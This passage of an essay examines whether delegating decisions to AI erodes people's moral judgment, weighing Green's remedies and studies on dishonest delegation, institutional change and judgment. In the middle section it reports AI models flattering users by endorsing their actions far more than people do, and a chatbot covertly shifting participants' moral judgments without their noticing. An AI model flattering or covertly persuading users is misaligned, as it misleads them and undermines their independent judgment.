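The experiment found what Ess calls no-skilling, not the loss of an existing skill. The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up with another week's work. The skill tested was technical, as it was for the Polish doctors.

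### Moral conduct and moral advice

Researchers have also studied how AI affects moral conduct, but they have mostly measured what people do while using it or just afterwards. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, a series of experiments in which people could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine and chose its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

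Delegation made it easier for people in these experiments to cheat, perhaps because they could ask for profit without having to state a false number. They had not forgotten that lying was wrong, and they might well have been honest again the next day if they had reported the die roll themselves. The experiments show that delegation influenced people's behavior at the time, but give no evidence about lasting effects on moral skill.

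The habit of honesty held up when people had to tell the lie themselves, but largely failed when they could leave it to a machine. This casts doubt on Green's remark that most people find it easy not to lie. He may have overestimated how much of the danger lies in hard cases.

Myra Cheng and colleagues studied advice instead of delegation in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, also from 2025. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then had participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

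Again, the researchers measured an immediate effect. A woman who decides not to apologize to her sister after a flattering conversation has judged badly that evening, but her ability to judge may be unchanged. Her preference for the flattering AI is more worrying in the long run, because if she keeps going back to it, she will get less practice at seeing a quarrel from the other side. That could plausibly lead to deskilling, but Cheng's team did not follow people long enough to see whether it did.

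Having an AI give reasons may not protect people either. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) presents evidence that an AI's justifications can make it seem unbiased and "ethically literate". The researchers found no significant difference between how much people conformed to the moral judgments of other people and how much they conformed to those of an AI that gave reasons. The explanations Yang points to might persuade people that someone has already done the thinking.

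One experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), did find a lasting change. Its 53 participants rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them, four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot made their judgments stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The participants did not realize it was trying to persuade them. Their views about punishment did not change, nor did their judgments of the scenarios they had discussed with the neutral chatbot.

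But a lasting change of opinion is different from a loss of skill. The experiment could not show whether someone who became more lenient about lying had become wiser or more foolish. The result fits Green's argument about practice less well than his warning that AI can change people's goals.

These were all experiments, so they can't show how often people give up their own moral judgment in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues instead analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. In about one conversation in 2,100, they saw a severe risk that Claude would lead the user to a value judgment that was not really the user's own. Such risks were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked Claude to write difficult personal messages and then apparently sent them word for word.

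One in 2,100 is a small share, but an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would produce nearly 48,000 such cases daily. The figure also leaves out systems like Ruth's ranking program, which people use without any conversation. Sharma's team found that the risks had become more common over time, which somewhat supports Green's prediction about delegation. But they did not test users' judgment after the conversations, so they could not tell whether anyone had lost skill.

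The wider literature has the same gap. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, collected 937 papers, but only 21 of the 584 empirical ones were about recent AI. On moral deskilling, they found mostly conceptual arguments, including Vallor's, and literature reviews. They cite one classroom study, by Ivanov, which found a modest effect but was not fully randomized. They think the result is consistent with AI replacing human contact and reflection.

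They searched only for harm and did not grade the quality of the studies, so their review is likely to overstate the evidence. They still found very little, which suggests that researchers had hardly begun to test the idea when the search ended in August 2025. The later experiments on chatbots and programmers measured opinions, intentions or learning. No one seems to have published a study that measures people's unaided moral judgment before and after a long period of leaving decisions to AI.

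## Green's proposals for keeping human judgment in use

In his 2019 essay, Green lists six ways AI could weaken people's moral abilities and proposes a remedy for each. When he wrote it, no one had yet measured a loss of moral skill.

| Threat | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Poor education, made worse by misinformation that AI spreads | Schools that teach practical wisdom and moral leadership as well as knowledge, with help from AI |
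| Distraction by games and apps | AI that filters out distractions and points out ethical issues |
| Technology that acts like a parent | AI that trains people in restraint, practical wisdom and courage |
| Stunted moral experience | More time face to face with other people |
| Ordinary life too complex to understand | AI that handles easier problems, so that people can work on the biggest, such as hunger and war |
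| Complexity used to deceive people | AI that exposes the deception |

Green mostly doesn't say who should carry out these proposals. Teachers would have to reward good judgment as well as right answers, and train students to notice when something is morally at stake. Designers would have to build products that take up less of people's attention, though Green knows that attention is worth billions of dollars to their employers. Users would have to refuse technology that treats them like children, and see more of each other. Green thinks most of moral life happens in everyday dealings with other people, so even a worthwhile activity leaves people with less practice if it keeps them apart.

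For the third remedy, Green says AI may help people develop moral maturity but must not make their decisions, because that would make them dependent.

This is hard to reconcile with the fifth remedy. An AI that solves people's easier problems is making some of their decisions, and people may need to make easy decisions to learn to recognize hard ones. Green admits that using AI to manage complexity will make people depend on it even more.

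The condition also would not have protected Ruth, who ran the hardship fund, because her company's system only ranked the requests and left the decision to her. To protect her, the condition would have to cover recommendations that nobody weighs.

Regular practice without the system might be the best answer to both problems. Each quarter, Ruth's company could pick ten of the forty requests at random and have her judge them before she saw the ranking. She would then decide forty cases a year herself and still depend on the system for the other 120, but she would be much more likely to notice when it put supervisors with dry houses at the top of the list.

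### Practicing on invented cases

In 2018 Green suggested that people might practice moral decisions in virtual reality simulations of hundreds of historical and fictional cases. A student might play an office clerk in occupied Paris whose manager wants a list of Jewish employees. In 2020 Green wrote that the danger of deskilling made ethics training more important than ever, and that people should look for ways AI could improve that training.

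Simulators are appealing because hard cases are rare. Ruth learned to phone the people who wrote least because of one man, the only such case she had in three years. A simulator could give her fifty in a week.

Vallor doubts that this kind of training can produce virtue. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) quotes her view that people can't acquire virtues in a classroom or even in a simulator. She thinks soldiers need the experience of real war, where success and failure have lifelong moral consequences.

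Hovd replies that most modern soldiers see too little combat to form virtues from it, so they must bring much of their character with them. He discusses Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, Thompson landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops. He had grown up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a Boy Scout and active in his church.

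If Hovd is right, moral skill carries over from one part of life to another. Coaching soccer, for example, could help Ruth maintain her judgment of hardship requests. This would make the training Green proposes more promising, though it would also make a general decline in moral skill less likely.

Thompson, though, learned from real people whom he could help or hurt. A student who hands over the list in virtual reality hurts no one and can take off the headset afterward. Simulated cases would probably do more to train people to notice what matters than to train courage. The designer of a moral case would also have to decide what counts as a good choice, whereas a flight simulator can show a pilot that he has crashed.

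Green wrote in 2018 that humanity already has many problems with moral education and that AI might not do any better. He also wondered whether AI teachers in virtual reality would improve education or just save money by putting millions of human teachers out of work.

But the training would be useful if it replaced some of the practice that people lose by delegating, even if it were no better than today's moral education. Researchers could test this by comparing people's unaided judgment before and after the training.

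### When AI does the noticing

Green's second remedy is an AI that points out ethical issues. He rightly says that people can't solve an ethical problem they never notice, but such an AI might weaken the attention it is supposed to train. The Polish doctors had been using a system that pointed out growths to them, and they found fewer when they worked without it.

O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, distinguish help that comes before a moral decision from help that comes during it. In their example, Flora is visiting her grandmother and wondering whether to eat the chicken that her grandmother has lovingly grilled. An assistant could remind her at that moment to think about her grandmother's feelings, because she has regretted forgetting them before. Or it could train her in advance to recognize what other people feel, perhaps with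 cases like those she will meet in her job.

The reminder may improve this lunch, but Flora could start waiting for reminders. If she trains in advance, she still has to notice for herself in the moment, so training fits Green's aims better.

An assistant could also wait until Flora had reached a tentative judgment and then tell her whether it was consistent with her values. O'Neill and colleagues include this among the kinds of help an assistant could give during a decision. Waiting seems safer than reminding her, because she has to look for the moral issues first.

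Ruth could use AI in the same order. According to the magazine Comment, Green discussed detecting hidden bias as one way AI can serve vulnerable people in a 2026 podcast. A system might review Ruth's past decisions and find that she had refused night-shift workers twice as often as day-shift workers with similar troubles. She would learn about her judgment and still make the next decision herself.

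Such assistants carry other risks. O'Neill and colleagues warn that they would need sensitive data about a person's morals, that outsiders would inevitably influence the assistants, and that users might adopt beliefs without adequate reasons.

### Three levels of caution

In their 2025 book, Scherz, Green and their co-authors sort tasks by how careful people should be about giving them to AI.

They recommend low caution for simple, repetitive tasks that follow fixed rules and have little to do with the purpose of the whole activity. Their example is tightening a bolt on an assembly line, which requires no judgment and gives the worker little room to learn more about how the car comes together. Even so, they want people who lose such jobs to find others, and they point out that a simple task can matter a great deal to someone, such as a physical therapy patient who may be proud to tighten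 a bolt again.

Technical tasks call for high caution if they are close to the purpose of the activity, leave much room for improvement and make people think. The co-authors are glad that calculators exist, but they want people to keep doing some mental arithmetic because they believe it is good for the mind.

Green and his co-authors argue that people should never wholly outsource tasks that leave much room for judgment, creativity, empathy, practical wisdom or critical thinking. Most crafts, repair work and professions involve such tasks. The co-authors assume that humans should take part in them and ask only how. They accept that a language model can usefully organize a mass of data, but they object when a student has one write an essay, because the student misses out on the thinking.

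The co-authors doubt that any universal rule can separate acceptable from harmful deskilling. Few people regret that metal tools made flint knapping unnecessary, but many regret that processed food has made people worse at cooking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will spare people mental effort that they need for the best kind of life. The co-authors conclude, without ridiculing him, that it was very hard to predict how writing would turn out.

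That makes "never" a strong word for their third group of tasks. The co-authors could be wrong about essays, just as Socrates could be wrong about writing. But judgment is a special case, because people need it to notice that they have lost something. A society could work out how to knap flint again if it regretted stopping, but it might not see any reason to regret giving up judgment.

### Applying the levels to AI agents

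AI agents, which pursue a goal with their own software tools, make the levels harder to apply. Scherz, Green and their co-authors mention scheduling meetings as one of the ordinary jobs an agent might do. Finding an hour when six people are free takes little judgment, much like tightening a bolt. But if no hour suits everyone, someone has to accept an inconvenient time, perhaps the father who collects his daughter at three or the colleague in Singapore who would be up at midnight. Choosing that person is a small question of fairness, and the agent may settle it before any human knows it came up.

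The right level of caution depends on who is delegating and why, as well as on the task. Writing software seems to call for high caution, at least for people who are still learning, since the junior programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less. But a retired teacher who wants an agent to write a program that renames 4,000 photographs has no programming skill to protect. An engineer who decides when a hospital's software may override a nurse is using moral judgment as well as technical skill.

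Suppose Ruth's company replaced its ranking system with an agent that read the requests, phoned the applicants and paid the grants. By the co-authors' standard, the company must "never wholly" leave this work to the agent. But Ruth could meet that standard just by clicking "accept" on every payment, since a human would still be taking part. To keep her judgment in use, she would have to do the parts where she might learn something unexpected, such as phoning the people who write least. The agent could check pay records and fill in forms.

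People usually give an agent a whole job, which may contain tasks of all three kinds. Someone therefore has to divide the job first, and dividing it well takes the same judgment that the division is meant to protect.

### Design and law

The co-authors' ideas about design draw on Ben Shneiderman, an expert on how people interact with computers, who thinks a machine can be highly automated and still leave its user in control. He gives the example of a device that lets hospital patients decide when to take pain relief. The device prevents an overdose, and clinicians can monitor its use. This design resembles the override Green suggested after the Germanwings crash.

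They also approve of AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and fill in the patient's record so the doctor can look at the patient instead of a screen. The co-authors see no particular human excellence in filling in a chart. But in the same chapter they argue that writing about a subject is part of learning it, and a doctor who writes her own notes has to decide which of the patient's remarks mattered. By their own reasoning, scribes may deserve high caution, even if the extra attention to patients makes them worth having.

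Their argument about self-driving cars is weaker. They think driving teaches patience, courtesy and care for pedestrians, so people who stop driving will lose moral as well as technical skills. But pedestrians bear much of the risk while drivers learn these virtues. People can learn patience in a supermarket line, where their failures are less dangerous to others.

On law and policy, the co-authors want governments and companies to limit manipulation. They suggest questions for distinguishing it from honest persuasion, such as whether the customer knows someone is trying to persuade her and whether the pitch works better when she is sad or angry. To protect attention, they favor exploring limits on autoplay, notifications, phones in schools and social media for young children. They also want people to know when and how AI is affecting them.

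Finally, they want people harmed by an AI's decision to have a right of appeal, and they want human judgment used from the start where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in medicine and criminal justice. They describe a Louisiana program called TIGER, which was supposed to identify help that would prepare prisoners for release. The state instead used TIGER's risk scores to deny some prisoners parole.

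Having people make the initial decisions would maintain moral skill better than a right to appeal automated ones. People who review appeals get some practice, but they see only the cases that someone complains about. The man who wrote Ruth two lines and slept in his car would probably not have appealed. Officials who never make initial decisions may also lack the experience to review them well.

The co-authors would also like to see AI spread more widely, through open models, smaller systems and shared ownership. They cite Mondragón, a Spanish group of 81 cooperatives with 70,000 employees, as evidence that a large business can work this way. Shared ownership wouldn't by itself give anyone practice in judgment, since members of a cooperative can accept an AI's suggestions without thinking, as anyone else can, but it would let them vote to keep some decisions for themselves. The co-authors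 say their ideas on design and decentralization are meant to inspire people, not as concrete policy recommendations.

### What individuals can't change alone

Most of Green's 2019 remedies depend on individual effort, but Hovd thinks the most likely source of ethical deskilling, at least in the military, is a change in what institutions can do. A basketball player can keep all his skills and still become less useful when the league changes its rules. Hovd argues that soldiers can likewise keep their character but no longer be equipped to act well when new technology changes their army.

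Hovd's example is the American use of drones. Drones made air strikes cheaper and safer for the attacker, so the United States could carry out more of them. A government lawyer argued that each strike was the same in principle as strikes in earlier wars. Hovd objects that this ignored scale, because the people below now lived under constant threat. An operator could judge every strike carefully and miss this. Hovd therefore expects leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign, to be affected more than operators.

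This example is closer to relative deskilling. It isn't moral deskilling by Green's definition, because nobody in it has lost a skill through lack of practice. But Hovd's point about institutions also applies to deskilling through lack of practice. Once Ruth's company expects her to spend her time on rosters and invoices, she can't go back to reading every request just by deciding to.

Green could answer that people run institutions, and that leaders need practiced judgment to see when a bigger program raises new moral questions. This is true, and it suggests that Ruth's managers need ethics training at least as much as she does. They would also have to give her back the hours. The 2025 book, with its proposals for law and design, deals with this problem better than the 2019 essay.

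Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, offer a rule that an institution could adopt. They treat judgment as a resource that fatigue and stress deplete and rest restores. Under their rule, people should not, by default, use an AI system whose workings they can't see. They should consider it only if they would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions ahead, and only after looking for safer help, such as a capable subordinate.

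In Wood and Rebera's main example, a military commander can handle the threats in front of her but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might then let a system shoot down incoming missiles and keep the other decisions for herself. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that runs from 100 to 0. Someone who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to 0, because otherwise she delegated more than she needed to.

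The rule would have helped Ruth, whose company did the opposite for six years. Forty requests in three months would hardly exhaust anyone, so she would have kept reading them herself. She would have used the ranking system only during the flood, and she would have had enough practice to check it.

But nobody has such a meter, and tired people often misjudge how tired they are. Wood and Rebera rely on honest self-knowledge, and on superiors who step in when a subordinate lacks it. Finishing the day close to 0 also seems unwise for anyone who might face an emergency that evening.

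Their rule also allows AI to make some decisions, which Green's condition forbids. The condition looks too strict here, since a missile may arrive before anyone can deliberate. Green recognized in 2020 that humans were already too slow to take part in some decisions, such as those in cyberattacks.

It is less clear that delegation can improve people's judgment, which moral upskilling would require. Wood and Rebera argue mainly that delegation lets people save their judgment for other decisions. They suggest that a focus on virtue and self-reflection may help people exchange technical skills for humanistic ones, but admit they have no sure way to protect a narrow skill that people always delegate first.

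Using judgment may tire a person today but strengthen her judgment over the years, as running does a runner's legs. If so, whether delegation improves judgment depends on how people use the time and energy they save. Ruth spent hers on rosters and invoices. If she had instead visited the applicants whose requests puzzled her, she might have become a better judge of hardship than she was before the system was introduced.
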